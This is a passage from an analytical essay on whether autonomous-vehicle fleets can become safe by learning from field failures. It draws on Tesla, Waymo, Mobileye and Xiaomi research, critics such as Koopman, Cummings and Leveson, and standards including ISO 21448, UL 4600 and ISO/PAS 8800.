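Much of the data a fleet records is useful even though nothing bad happened. Elluswamy (2025), in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, showed clips of rare scenes that Tesla owners had encountered while driving manually. He said the company could not easily stage such scenes because it would have to reproduce the position and speed of every vehicle. Old failures also stay useful, because engineers can replay even a year-old failure on the latest network.

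Simulation can supply lessons before an event happens. Waymo (2026) introduced a simulator that generates camera and lidar images, and showed its software evading a wrong-way vehicle. The simulation followed a real event at first and then continued with generated images. Waymo says it is investing in such simulation because finding every edge case on the road is impossible.

Waymo's cars also carry a separate safety system that checks each path the driving network proposes against physical limits and traffic law, and can block it. Engineers can therefore get a recording of a bad decision by the network without the car crashing. The system fits oddly with the rest of the argument, though, because the limits it enforces are requirements that somebody set in advance.

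Close calls are far more common than crashes in ordinary traffic, so the premise is probably true of most lessons. Neither Elluswamy's talks nor Waymo's posts give the share of fixes that began with a harmless event. The exceptions could also be the lessons that matter most. When a car passes too close to a dog walker, its engineers get a warning because the car can be too close without hitting anyone. If a car cannot detect a person lying in the road, they get that warning only if it happens to pass to one side.

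### Generalising from examples

The argument depends most on fixes generalising. Koopman's long-tailed world has 100,000 kinds of surprise. If fixing one kind also fixed 999 others like it, there would in effect be only 100 kinds, as in his short-tailed world.

Tesla's best evidence is that its software worked in China. Elluswamy said that Tesla had "literally zero China data" when it first released the software there. He showed a clip of a car that met another on a narrow mountain road with no room to pass, then reversed a long way until it reached a gap. In another clip, from the United States, cyclists fell into the path of an empty robotaxi, which swerved around them and returned to its lane.

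His favourite example is less clear evidence of generalisation. A car ahead of a Tesla spun on a slippery highway, hit the barrier and bounced back. The Tesla was already braking at about 4 m/s² before the other car reached the barrier, while that car was still moving out of the Tesla's way. Elluswamy said this behaviour emerges only with many training examples of such cases. If so, the network may have been relying on similar examples rather than generalising to a new situation. The Chinese road is better evidence, but companies choose which videos to show, and a video of a success does not show how often the software fails.

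Waymo has studied the question more systematically. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) measured how a driving model improves with its size, training data and the computing power used to train it. The model takes five seconds of a scene as input and predicts the next 11 seconds of movement for eight road users at once. The training data covered 447,000 hours, or 5.6 million miles, all driven by human safety drivers. The researchers trained 84 models, with between 900,000 and 118 million adjustable weights, at seven levels of computing power.

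They scored each model by its loss, which is higher the less probability the model gave to what actually happened. The best loss at each level of computing power followed a curve:

L(C) = aC^b + L∞

Here C is the computing power used in training, and a, b and L∞ are constants fitted to the results. Since b is negative, the first term shrinks as C grows, and the loss approaches the floor L∞. The best model size grew as C^0.63 and the best number of training examples as C^0.44, so a developer with ten times the computing power should make the model about 4.3 times larger and train it on about 2.8 times as many examples. The best driving models were also about 50 times smaller than language models trained with the same computing power. The researchers suspect that driving models need relatively more data because uncommon manoeuvres make up so little of it.

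A lower loss is useful only if the car drives better, and Elluswamy has warned that a model trained on a large amount of human driving can look "amazing" on recordings and still drive badly. Baniodeh and colleagues therefore had their models drive a simulated car through 30-second scenes, in traffic that partly reacted to it. A run failed if the car caused a collision, or if it travelled a much longer or shorter distance than the human driver had. Failures fell as computing power rose, along a curve of the same general shape as the loss curve. Waymo's *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving* (2025) presents the study as confirmation that more data and computing power can improve automated vehicles.

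Another of the study's experiments suggests that a fleet can learn from the drivers around it. The researchers trained models on the movements of everyone except Waymo's own car, then tested them on that car. Ten miles of observing other road users were as useful for training as two or three miles of a safety driver's demonstration. However, Waymo's cars made all the observations, so the other drivers were on the same roads in the same conditions.

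### Average error and rare cases

The main objection to this evidence is that a model can improve on average without improving in the rare cases that kill people. Suppose a test has 1,000 scenes, and failures fall from 200 to 100 as the model grows. If ten of the scenes contain a motorcyclist lying in the road, both the smaller and larger models could fail all ten without changing those totals.

Waymo's results do not rule this out. The simulated scenes were chosen to be interesting and varied, which helps, but driving too slowly and hitting somebody count equally as failures. The model's inputs were a map, traffic light states, and the position, speed and size of nearby road users. It received no camera images, so the study could not test whether a larger model would notice a rope across the lane. The study also did not test the loop itself, because nobody searched for failures and added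 examples of them between one model and the next.

Baniodeh and colleagues caution that ordinary behaviour such as driving straight dominates their data, and that they would need a wider range of computing power to establish a power law for simulated driving. They also could not tell whether the floor in the loss comes from the unpredictability of traffic or from defects in the study, such as too little data and overlapping examples.

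Evidence that scaling improves a network is only indirect evidence that fixing particular failures does. That evidence does show that there is something general to learn about driving, and that larger models learn more of it. To show that the loop converges, developers would need to measure performance on rare cases separately.

### Mobileye's variant

Mobileye's chief executive Amnon Shashua and its technology chief Shai Shalev-Shwartz also raise this objection, but conclude that the loop can be repaired. In some versions of the scaling curve, error falls in proportion to the amount of data raised to the power −0.1. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) calculate in *Driving The Long Tail* that cutting the loss from 10^−2 to 10^−6 would then take about 10^40 times as many parameters and as much data. They take this exponent from work on language models, so the figure is not a forecast for driving,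 but even a much steeper curve would still require an impossible amount of data.

They explain the slowness in a companion piece. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, begin with the fact that a driver often has several good options. One driver waits behind a slow cyclist and another overtakes, both safely, and each recording contains only one choice. During training, the first recording pushes the network's weights one way and the second pushes them back. These pushes cancel on average, but they leave behind random noise, which grows with the square root of the number of training steps. Examples of a rare case push consistently in one direction, but there are few of them. The ratio of useful signal to noise is therefore approximately

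signal / noise ≈ p√(Td)

where p is the share of training examples that show the rare case, T is the number of training steps, and d is the number of values that describe each example. For the network to learn the case reliably, the ratio must reach some fixed level, so T must be at least about 1/(dp²). A case that is ten times rarer takes a hundred times as many steps.

The effect on overall progress depends on the shape of the tail. If the frequency of the k-th most common rare case is proportional to 1/k^β, where β is greater than 1, the error after T steps falls as T^(−(β − 1)/(2β)). For β = 2, the exponent is −1/4. For a heavier tail with β = 1.25, it is −0.1, so halving the error takes about 1,000 times as many steps.

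The derivation uses a simple network with one hidden layer and artificial data in which 90% of the examples are of one common type with two equally good answers. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suspect but have not proved that deep networks do even worse, and they do not measure β for real driving. The calculation still gives a reason to run a data engine. Engineers can raise p, the share of training examples that show a motorcyclist lying in the road, even though they cannot change how often this happens. Raising p from one in a million to one in a thousand cuts the required steps by a factor of a million. Mobileye accepts that searching a fleet for rare events already helps in this way, so its disagreement with Tesla is smaller than it appears.

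Its proposal is to separate finding failures from fixing them. Ordinary training reduces the average loss over all examples. An older method called boosting concentrates on the examples with the worst results, but one wrongly labelled image can then absorb much of the effort. "Scenario boosting" looks for the worst kind of scene:

min over θ, max over s, of E[loss on G(s)]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, s for a kind of scene such as "motorcycle rider head-on to traffic", and G(s) for a set of variations on it. E is the average over those variations. One program searches for the s with the highest average loss, and training then changes θ to reduce that loss. A single bad label has little effect on the average if the network does well on the other variations.

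Mobileye's search tool, Meteor, uses a library of millions of hours of video. A model that handles both images and text first writes a description of about 120 words for each clip and scores the clip for features such as rarity and visibility. When the driving software fails, Meteor proposes a reason. In one example, it suggested that the software relied on seeing a head, torso and legs together, and so gave too little weight to partly hidden people. It then searched the library for phrases such as "torso visible, no legs" and "feet hidden by car hood". If the software does much worse than average on the clips that Meteor finds, Meteor accepts the explanation and adds a selection of those clips to the training data.

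Some kinds of scene are too rare even for that library. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) describes a second tool, Genario, which generates realistic artificial scenes of the failure that Meteor has identified. It can vary the shape and position of an obstacle and show the same scene at night, in fog or in snow.

Naming the failure is closer to writing a requirement than adding another thousand clips is. An engineer can read "people whose legs are hidden" and ask whether it should include a person in a wheelchair with a blanket over their legs. But Meteor starts from a failure, so a label or other record must first show that the software was wrong.

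Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conclude that the long tail is "huge, but it is enumerable". Mobileye's posts support this claim with examples of what the tools find, but give no failure rates from before and after a fix. Mobileye also leaves out "black swans", combinations of conditions so unusual that the company thinks nobody can realistically train for them. By Mobileye's own account, then, the loop can converge only for failures that repeat.

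### Adding reasons to the training data

After a failure, engineers usually add a clip and the right answer. *DriveFoundry* (2026), from Xiaomi's electric car division, reports measurements for a loop in which they also record which features of the scene matter to the decision and several other things the car could have done. They assess each alternative for safety, comfort, efficiency, compliance with rules, and following the route. For the bicycle on a rack, the record might link "the bicycle is fixed to the car" with "follow at the normal distance", and add that the answer would change if the bicycle were rolling along by itself.

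The records help engineers work out what went wrong. *DriveFoundry* divides the cost of a bad decision into two parts:

loss = (best possible action − best action considered) + (best action considered − action chosen)

Each term is the value of that action. If the first difference is large, the network did not propose a good manoeuvre and needs examples of one. If the second is large, the network proposed a good manoeuvre but ranked it too low, so the engineers correct the assessments. A model drafts the new annotations and people correct them, and their corrections also serve as training data for the annotating model. The driving network then trains on the corrections and a sample of older data, so that its earlier performance is less likely to degrade.

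The most relevant tests used two situations in which similar-looking scenes call for different actions. In one, the car had to change lanes early for roadworks that blocked its lane, but stay in its lane if the roadworks were beside it. In the other, it had to go round a stopped vehicle but wait behind a queue. Each test had 200 clips. Both versions of the network received 20,000 new training examples, half of them scenes where the manoeuvre would be wrong. The version that also learned the reasons passed 84.5% of the roadworks clips, compared with 60.5% for the version that didn't. For stopped vehicles, the figures were 73.5% and 45.5%.

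This is good evidence for a limited form of the generalisation premise. The two versions had the same number of new examples, so the difference suggests that a network can get more from each example if it also learns why the answer is right. The better version still failed 31 of the 200 roadworks clips and 53 of the 200 stopped-vehicle clips.

*DriveFoundry* also shows that collisions can fall without a drop in average error. On a broader set of 2,574 difficult examples, adding a component that predicts what the cameras would see after each manoeuvre cut the collision rate from 13.17% to 11.40%. The average distance between the planned and recorded paths did not change at three seconds and rose slightly at five seconds, from 1.46 to 1.47 metres, so a team that measured only this distance would have concluded that the component was useless.

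The full model, with nine billion parameters, also drove through 1,607 simulated scenarios. It had a close encounter with another road user in 19.1% of them, compared with 21.9% for Alpamayo 2 Super, an NVIDIA model nearly four times its size. It left the road in 9.8%, compared with 10.3% for NVIDIA's model, which made more progress along the route and had the better overall score. These rates of close encounters and road departures are far too high for a car without a driver, though the tests are deliberately difficult and Xiaomi is aiming for driver assistance and Level 3.

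These figures compare different designs and kinds of training data. None of them shows whether the failure rate keeps falling as engineers repeat the loop, which convergence requires. *DriveFoundry* notes as a limitation that the balance between better planning and keeping the network's other skills still needs testing over repeated rounds of training. Its road tests showed only that the system could run in a real car, making ten decisions a second.

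## The case that it is patching after harm

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, calls the simplest version of the loop "drive/fail/fix". In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he warned that it might never make an automated vehicle acceptably safe. Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University and former safety adviser at NHTSA, and Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies how software contributes to accidents, supply further grounds for doubt. Critics of the loop make four separate arguments:

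- There are too many surprises to meet one at a time.
- An added example contains no rule that anyone can review.
- Many of the failures did not need discovering.
- The people who bear the risk never agreed to it.

The argument about failures that did not need discovering is the hardest to answer, and it would hold even if the tail were short.

### Too many surprises

Koopman compares severe crashes to lottery jackpots. Someone who studied a million Powerball tickets would learn a lot about losing tickets and small prizes, but would probably never see a prize of a million dollars. Severe crashes are also very rare per mile, so a company can record an enormous amount of driving and still have almost no examples of the crashes it most needs to prevent.

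He also doubts that the surprises will run out, because so many depend on local habits. His examples include chairs that residents put out to reserve parking spaces, and students who run across a busy road because class is about to start. Streets also change, and Cummings pointed out in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* that developers must keep updating their models for new kinds of scooters, bicycles and construction zones, and that a fleet may misjudge buses when it moves to a city with different ones.

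Developers can look for surprises in simulation and on test tracks, where nobody gets hurt. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, objected that each "only tests things you have thought of". The objection is weaker now because tools like Mobileye's can generate variations that no engineer imagined, though these tools still start from a kind of scene that somebody recorded or described. Koopman expects generated data to help but thinks it probably won't be enough.

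Human drivers also meet situations they have never seen before, and most of them cope. Koopman once saw a person at the side of the road and a dog in the middle of it, standing on its hind legs. The dog was straining against a cable leash that he couldn't see. He had no training for that situation, but he slowed down because he noticed that he didn't understand the scene.

This is why Koopman wants vehicles to detect when a situation is unfamiliar and stay safe while they resolve it. If a car could do this reliably, its engineers would not need to prepare it for every rare situation. Robotaxi companies already employ remote assistants, who help cars from an operations centre, and Koopman takes this as an admission that training alone won't cover everything. For this to work, the car has to detect when it needs help, and the assistant has to understand the scene, have enough time and control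 to deal with it, and make the right decision. The car's part is especially difficult because neural networks tend to be overconfident about unfamiliar things. A car may not request help with a rope across the lane, for example, because it hasn't detected the rope.

An unexpected situation can also affect many cars at once. A post from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society quotes Waymo's explanation of the traffic jams during a San Francisco power cut in December 2025. Waymo's cars were designed to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that Saturday. But the cars sometimes sent requests for a person to confirm, and so many requests came at once that a backlog built up and some cars blocked the streets.

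Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) suggested in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that fixing failures as they appear could be defensible if the developer monitors unusual events aggressively and responds to near misses before a similar case causes a loss. The developer would also have to show that the remaining probability of a loss was low enough, and allow for many cars meeting the same problem at once, as they did in the power cut. Even with a long tail, then, whether harm comes before the fix depends on how often a near miss comes first and whether the company acts on it.

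### Examples without a rule

According to the slides *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements*, which set out a view similar to Leveson's, flawed requirements are the usual cause of software-related accidents. Engineers make a wrong assumption about the machine or about what the computer should do, or they leave out a condition that later occurs, and the software then does what they specified.

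Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* gives the Mars Polar Lander as an example of a loss in which the components worked as designed. NASA lost the craft during its descent in 1999. Most likely, its legs jolted as they unfolded, and the software registered this as touchdown and cut the engines about 40 metres above the surface. Engineers knew that the legs could produce such a signal, but the software's requirements didn't mention it. An investigator could find that omission by reading the documents.

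A repair that consists only of adding images produces no such document. In March 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, ran into the back of an articulated bus. According to Cummings, Cruise explained that the software had estimated where the rear of the bus was from the dimensions of an ordinary bus, and had rejected correct lidar measurements. One possible response is to add several thousand images of articulated buses to the training data. Another is to write a rule that the software must never discard a solid lidar return because a prediction puts the object somewhere else.

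The images should help with articulated buses, but nobody can tell by looking at them whether they will also help with a car transporter or a lorry towing a boat. A tester could use the rule to test the car with all three, and a reviewer could ask what the car should do when lidar picks up a cloud of steam. If the car later hits a trailer, investigators can check whether the car broke the rule or the rule was badly written.

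Leveson draws a parallel with the high-pressure steam engines of the early nineteenth century, which exploded frequently. Engineers added safety devices, but these failed because nobody properly understood what was happening inside the boiler. Accident rates fell rapidly only after engineers gained that understanding. Koopman has a similar worry about networks that go directly from camera images to steering. He suspects they make sophisticated driving easier to achieve but bad habits harder to remove, because engineers can't tell which training data will change a habit. Cummings made a related point in The Verge's *Why Waymo is having a hard time stopping for school buses* (2026). Older systems had separate components for detecting objects and applying explicit safety rules, and she thinks Waymo's problems have "all the hallmarks" of a change of architecture. Waymo says it mixes the two approaches.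 Koopman and Cummings are making informed guesses about software they haven't inspected.

Developers can partly answer this argument. Reviewers can read a stored test with a pass mark, Mobileye's Meteor names each failure, and Xiaomi's engineers record the reasons for the right action. Writing a rule also doesn't make a network obey it, so developers would still need the images of articulated buses. The argument is therefore a good one against a company that only adds examples, but much weaker against one that also writes down what it thinks the examples teach. Leveson (2020), in *Are you sure your software will not kill anyone?*, would still object to the order, since she rejects building the software's architecture before working out the requirements.

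### Failures that needed no discovering

Passing a school bus while children are getting on or off is illegal in all 50 US states, and learner drivers study the rule before their test. NHTSA describes a Waymo car that stopped beside such a bus, then drove around its front, near children who were getting off, and continued down its other side. The Autopian's *Waymo Robotaxis Are Still Not Stopping For School Buses* objects that school buses "are not exotic edge cases". NHTSA attributes 61 deaths between 2000 and 2023 to drivers illegally passing school buses, so the danger was also well known.

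Waymo's recall report said that a car that had stopped for a bus might drive on to get out of the way, because its software had determined that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. If so, Waymo's engineers had failed to settle which of two rules came first, as in the hypothetical case of the ambulance at the red light. Koopman replies in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that this explanation doesn't match the videos, many of which show cars that never visibly stopped or slowed. If he is right, the software was breaking a rule that needed no clarification. An engineer could have used the traffic code to write a test for either fault before the first car was deployed.

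The same applies to some of the Cruise incidents that Cummings describes, in which cars drove through active firefighting scenes and over fallen power lines. There is also some evidence that the main kinds of trouble on the road are already known. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) tested a method that groups failures without predefined categories. From 1,500 dashcam videos of crashes and near misses, the method produced groups that closely matched a list of pre-crash situations from the US Department of Transportation's Volpe Center.

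People were driving in all of those videos, however, and software also fails in ways that people don't. Cummings's example is phantom braking, in which a car brakes hard for no visible reason. By May 2022, NHTSA had received 758 complaints about it from owners of two Tesla models with driver assistance. Driver's handbooks don't cover this failure, and Cummings herself says nobody anticipated it.

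Developers can fairly say that no list of requirements engineers wrote in advance has ever been complete, but that doesn't excuse leaving out a requirement that is written in the law. Wendy Ju, who studies human-robot interaction at Cornell Tech, rightly told The Verge that much of what happens on real roads is hard for engineers to anticipate. She also said that every driver has trouble around school buses.

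Her point is stronger when applied to recognition. Koopman lists some of the stop signs a car may meet near a school: one held up by a crossing guard or hanging upside down from the guard's hand, one extended from a bus or folded away, and one printed on a child's backpack. Developers knew from the start that a car must stop for a loading school bus, but a network may still need thousands of images to recognise every form of the signal. They will need a data engine for this even if their requirements include every traffic law from the first day.

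Foreseeability does change when the testing should happen and what the company should do if the car fails. Koopman argues that Waymo should have excluded loading school buses from its ODD until it could handle them. Since 2016, Austin's school district has had an app that tracks its buses, and Koopman notes that districts publish their stops and times. Cummings estimated that avoiding the buses would restrict service for about 45 minutes each morning and afternoon. The district asked Waymo to stop operating at those times, and Waymo declined. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company believed its updated software already did better than human drivers in these situations.

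### Risk without consent

Waymo may have been right about human drivers, but the children at the bus stop had no say in whether Waymo relied on that belief. Koopman objects that Waymo likes the odds, "but it is not their gamble to make". Reed, in *Technology Assessments and Social Experiments*, describes automated cars as a social experiment that few people have consented to join. In 2018 one of Uber's test vehicles killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its head told everyone who uses roads where companies test such systems that the crash "was about you", as quoted in *The Lesson Learned from the Tempe Arizona Autonomous Driving System Testing Fatality*.

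Developers cannot get consent from every pedestrian in Austin, so the argument needs a workable substitute. In *Three Principles for Testing Safety Critical Robotics and AI In Public*, Millar and Heppner (2023) draw on medicine to propose that developers report adverse events for the public to examine, adopt informed consent practices, and have procedures for ending an experiment. They do not ask for randomised trials or for heavy testing of every robot before release. Of the three principles, the one about ending an experiment would have mattered most in Austin, where a public body asked for a pause but could not impose one.

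Human drivers also learn on public roads, and new drivers don't need their neighbours' consent to drive alone. Koopman answers that people at least respond to correction, and concludes that they are more trainable than Waymo's cars. Austin had issued more than 7,000 violations to drivers who passed its school buses, and about 98% of those who received one in the first semester did not receive a second.

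The figure is weaker evidence than it looks. By Koopman's own rough estimate, only about 1% of human drivers in the area had been caught, so nearly everyone would have avoided a second ticket even if they had learned nothing from the first. A better reason to treat new drivers and robotaxis differently is that a new driver's bad habit affects one car, whereas mistakes and fixes in a fleet's software affect all its cars. New drivers also have to pass a test set by someone else. Robotaxi developers often don't, although Cummings called for clear criteria and certification before such systems reach the public in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (2021).

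Companies' stronger reply is that the people who never consented may be safer anyway. IIHS, a research institute funded by US insurers, found in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that Waymo's cars in four cities had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting crashes that a person would typically report to the police. If that holds, a pedestrian who insisted on a human driver would usually be choosing the greater risk.

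Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, object that a lower total can hide a transfer of risk from one group to another. Suppose robotaxis cut deaths among people in cars from 100 a year to 60, but raise deaths among pedestrians from 20 to 30 (invented figures). Thirty fewer people die, but pedestrians who never ride in a robotaxi are worse off. Waymo's figures don't show this happening to pedestrians in general, since it reports 12 times fewer crashes that injure them than its human benchmark. The worry has to be about smaller groups, such as children crossing in front of a bus, whose risk could rise without visibly changing the total.

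Averages also cover many versions of the software. Koopman (2025) pointed out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that each update may invalidate the experience gathered before it. He would replace the single average with several conditions that a vehicle must meet together, which the abstract of his talk at the Autonomous Vehicle Technology Expo (2026) calls "multi-constraint satisfaction". *The Waymo School Bus Problem* sets the condition that a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver in any specific situation.

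Taken literally, that seems too strict, because it would keep a car off the road for one weakness even if the car saved lives everywhere else. Lack of consent is a poor reason to forbid robotaxis altogether, since it would also rule out new drivers and most new vehicles. It becomes a good reason once the company knows about a particular danger and could easily avoid it.

### What aviation adds

Defenders of the loop sometimes point to aviation, which became very safe partly because people investigated crashes and fixed the causes. Koopman accepts that early aviation worked this way. But he denies that waiting for planes to crash could have produced today's safety record, which he credits to proactive work, industry standards and independent checks.

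Even when aviation safety changes follow a crash, the process involves more than a company patching its own software. An official body independent of the airline and the manufacturer investigates, then publishes its findings and recommendations. If the regulator finds that a type of aircraft is unsafe, it can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to every operator of that type in its jurisdiction. One airline's accident can therefore lead to repairs on aircraft at airlines that have never had the problem. Pilots also report near misses confidentially, in the United States through a system that NASA has run since 1976.

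Leveson's account of a 1995 crash near Cali, Colombia, shows how much an open investigation can reveal. The pilot of an American Airlines jet wanted a radio beacon called Rozo and typed "R", the letter on the chart. The flight computer used that letter for another beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains. Leveson lists seven possible explanations for the link between the typing and the turn, involving the crew, the computer's design, the airline's training, the chart supplier and the lack of an international standard. An airline that investigated privately might have retrained its pilots and left every other airline with the same charts. Publishing an investigation does not guarantee that people will learn from it, though. Leveson analysed reports on aerospace accidents involving software and found that most went no further than assigning blame, usually to the operators.

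Waymo's fixes reach only Waymo's cars, so a competitor may not fix the same problem until its own car hits a pedestrian. Recall reports are public, and the NTSB investigated the Tempe crash much as it would a plane crash, but most software changes go through neither process. Koopman, in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, asks how many other incidents ended in a quick fix that never became a recall. Federal crash reports can't answer that question. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) calls them the only national archive for tracking the safety of these vehicles, but they don't include the miles driven, which Waymo publishes voluntarily and other companies do not.

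Koopman's 2018 slides called on companies to share data on scenarios and obstacles. *Mutual Benefit* (2024) argues for sharing on ethical grounds, since companies collect this data about the public in public spaces. Companies have commercial reasons to refuse. They also have a technical reason, because their cars carry different sensors in different places, so one company's recordings may be of limited use to another, and its network weights even less useful. An airworthiness directive avoids this problem because it is a written instruction. A description of the situation and of what the car should have done would be just as easy to share, but a company whose fix consists of 20,000 clips and a retrained network would first have to write one.

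## The case for writing requirements first

Some engineers and regulators accept the loop if a company writes down three things before its cars carry passengers: the limits the cars must keep to, the results that would make it restrict or stop the service, and what it must report to outsiders. They think the company can then learn from the fleet as quickly as it likes within those limits. Koopman, Kane and Black's conditions for fixing failures as they appear come close to this view, but most of the detail is in technical standards and vehicle regulations.

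### Known and unknown, safe and unsafe

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a failed sensor. A related standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that remain when everything works as designed, a subject known as the "safety of the intended functionality". For example, a working camera can fail to detect a red light against a low sun.

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether engineers know about them and whether the vehicle handles them safely:

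| | The car copes | The car does not cope |
|---|---|---|
| **Engineers know about it** | Area 1: a queue at a red light | Area 2: a red light against a low sun, after a test has exposed the problem |
| **Engineers don't know about it** | Area 4: a pedestrian in a bear costume, for whom the car would stop anyway | Area 3: the balloon's rope, before a car drives into it |

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) summarises the work the standard requires. Engineers specify the system, evaluate known hazardous scenarios, show that the remaining risk from unknown ones meets their acceptance criteria, and set up a process for monitoring vehicles in the field.

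A scenario should move through the areas in a fixed order. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes this order for simulation. The simulator reveals an area 3 scenario when it finds a layout, such as a narrow passage, in which the navigation software breaches its safety limits. Engineers record the scenario, which moves it to area 2. They then change the design and show that the remaining risk is acceptable, which moves it to area 1. An event from the fleet can take the same route, but members of the public may have been present when it happened.

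Engineers can estimate how dangerous area 3 is as a whole, even though nobody can list its contents. Suppose the criterion is at most one dangerous surprise per 10 million kilometres (an invented figure). If the fleet drives N kilometres without one, and surprises occur independently at a steady rate, engineers can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/N per kilometre. They therefore need about 30 million kilometres with no dangerous surprise to show that the fleet meets the criterion. The estimate holds only if the roads and the software stay the same, but the purpose of a data engine is to change the software.

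*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives two more reasons to keep monitoring cars after release. Engineers may have overlooked a hazardous scenario, and real conditions may differ from the ones they assumed. The paper calls for a system that monitors customers' cars for departures from expected behaviour, with precautionary measures ready when one appears. Its example is BMW's Personal Pilot L3, a Level 3 system, for which the analysis includes how often cars perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, bringing themselves to a safe stop. A rise in such stops could reveal a problem before anyone is hit. The framework's developers report that the BMW system is operating within expected norms.

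A data engine could detect the same rise, but a trigger can collect clips for years without anyone deciding how many would be too many.

Monitoring does not guarantee that area 3 becomes much less dangerous. In Koopman's long-tailed example, engineers move about a thousand kinds of surprise out of area 3, and the rate of surprises barely changes. With an acceptance criterion, this would at least be visible, because the measured rate would stay above the criterion no matter how many fixes the company could list.

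### A limit for school buses

UL 4600, a safety standard for automated vehicles, ties this monitoring to the safety case. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) notes that the standard does not prescribe a design process or a safety method. Koopman and Widen point out that it defines "safe" as having an acceptable remaining risk according to the safety case, so whoever writes the safety case also decides what "safe" means. The standard does supply long lists of prompts to make safety case writers think about unusual features of the ODD.

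With that much freedom, a company could write a persuasive safety case and never look at it again. UL 4600 therefore requires safety performance indicators (SPIs). According to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024), companies use SPIs to keep checking the safety case against fleet data and to take countermeasures when they detect a violation. An SPI consists of a measurement, a limit, and a claim in the safety case that is false if the measurement passes the limit. A useful measurement such as average braking smoothness is an SPI only if a safety claim depends on it.

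A company might claim that a car that has stopped for a loading school bus will stay stopped until the bus's red lights turn off. To check this, the company has to define an encounter (a bus within 50 metres with its red lights flashing) and a failure (the car moves more than half a metre before the lights turn off, unless a police officer waves it on). It also needs a limit on failures, say one in 100,000 encounters, and a planned response if they exceed it, such as keeping its cars away from school bus routes at loading times. These figures are invented.

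Suppose the fleet has 20,000 encounters in an autumn term. If the failure rate is exactly at the limit, the expected number of failures is m = 20,000/100,000 = 0.2, and the chance of seeing k or more is

P = 1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2! + … + m^(k−1)/(k−1)!)

If the claim is true, the chance of at least one failure is 18%, so a single failure proves little. The chance of two or more is 1.8%, and of five or more about one in 440,000. After five failures, we can treat the claim as false, even if every child was safely on the pavement each time. A company that counted only injuries would miss these failures.

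One failure can be enough if engineers find the cause. If the car drove on because its software had classified it as blocking the bus, the car will do so again whenever the software makes that classification, so engineers don't need to wait for four more failures.

Confirming the claim takes much longer than refuting it. By the 3/N rule, the company would need about 300,000 encounters without a failure, or fifteen such terms. The company has to launch on other evidence, such as simulation and track tests, and the SPI then provides an early warning if that evidence was misleading.

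Setting the limit early also changes what people argue about after a failure. When Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating at loading times, the two sides had to argue in the middle of a school year about what level of performance was acceptable. With an agreed limit, they could have counted the failures and compared the total with it. However, a company that sets its own limit can choose a lax one, and outsiders can object only if they know what it is.

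An SPI can also undercount. A car that fails to recognise a school bus records no encounter, and therefore no failure, so the count leaves out some of the worst cases. The company also needs data from other sources, such as the district's bus-tracking app and its violation notices. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* raises the question of whether a set of SPIs covers the safety case well enough, and proposes "meta-SPIs" to check the SPIs. The number of violations the school district recorded and the company missed would be a good meta-SPI.

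### Specifying the data in advance

Salay and Czarnecki objected to training sets because an omission is hard to spot in a million images. ISO/PAS 8800, a newer specification for AI in road vehicles, addresses this by treating the dataset as a safety-related product with its own requirements, design, tests and maintenance. Abbaspour and colleagues list nine properties that the specification uses to derive dataset requirements: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability.

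Engineers can look for gaps in a dataset before they collect it. In one method, they apply guidewords such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to each kind of data they plan to collect. Applying "no" to pedestrians at night leads them to ask what would happen if the dataset had none. Someone who applied "less" to people's clothing would have had a fair chance of thinking of road workers in yellow. Abbaspour and colleagues warn that the method is laborious and depends on the judgement of experts, who have to think of clothing before they can apply a guideword to it.

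The resulting requirements can be very simple. One of the paper's examples requires at least 10,000 images with complete labels for training and validation. A set of 11,000 images fails if only 9,500 have labels. Software can check this in seconds, but it would also pass 10,000 labeled images of the same sunny crossing. Reviewers must therefore also trace the number back to the safety requirement it serves and ask whether it is large enough for the ODD.

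Another example requirement allows labelled pedestrians into the dataset only if no more than 70% of the person is hidden. This would probably exclude a child whose legs are all that is visible under a parked van. There may be a good reason for the limit, since labels on barely visible people are often unreliable, but a reviewer who reads it can ask how the network will learn to detect that child. If the labellers had skipped such images without a written requirement, the dataset would have had the same gap, but reviewers would have had no stated limit to question.

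After release, engineers compare images from the road with those in the training set and watch for drops in the network's confidence. Either check can reveal that conditions have changed. Engineers can then add what they learn from the fleet to the specification as well as the dataset. For the bicycle on a rack, the company might specify "at least 2,000 images of bicycles on vehicles, including buses, with a quarter of them at night" (invented figures).

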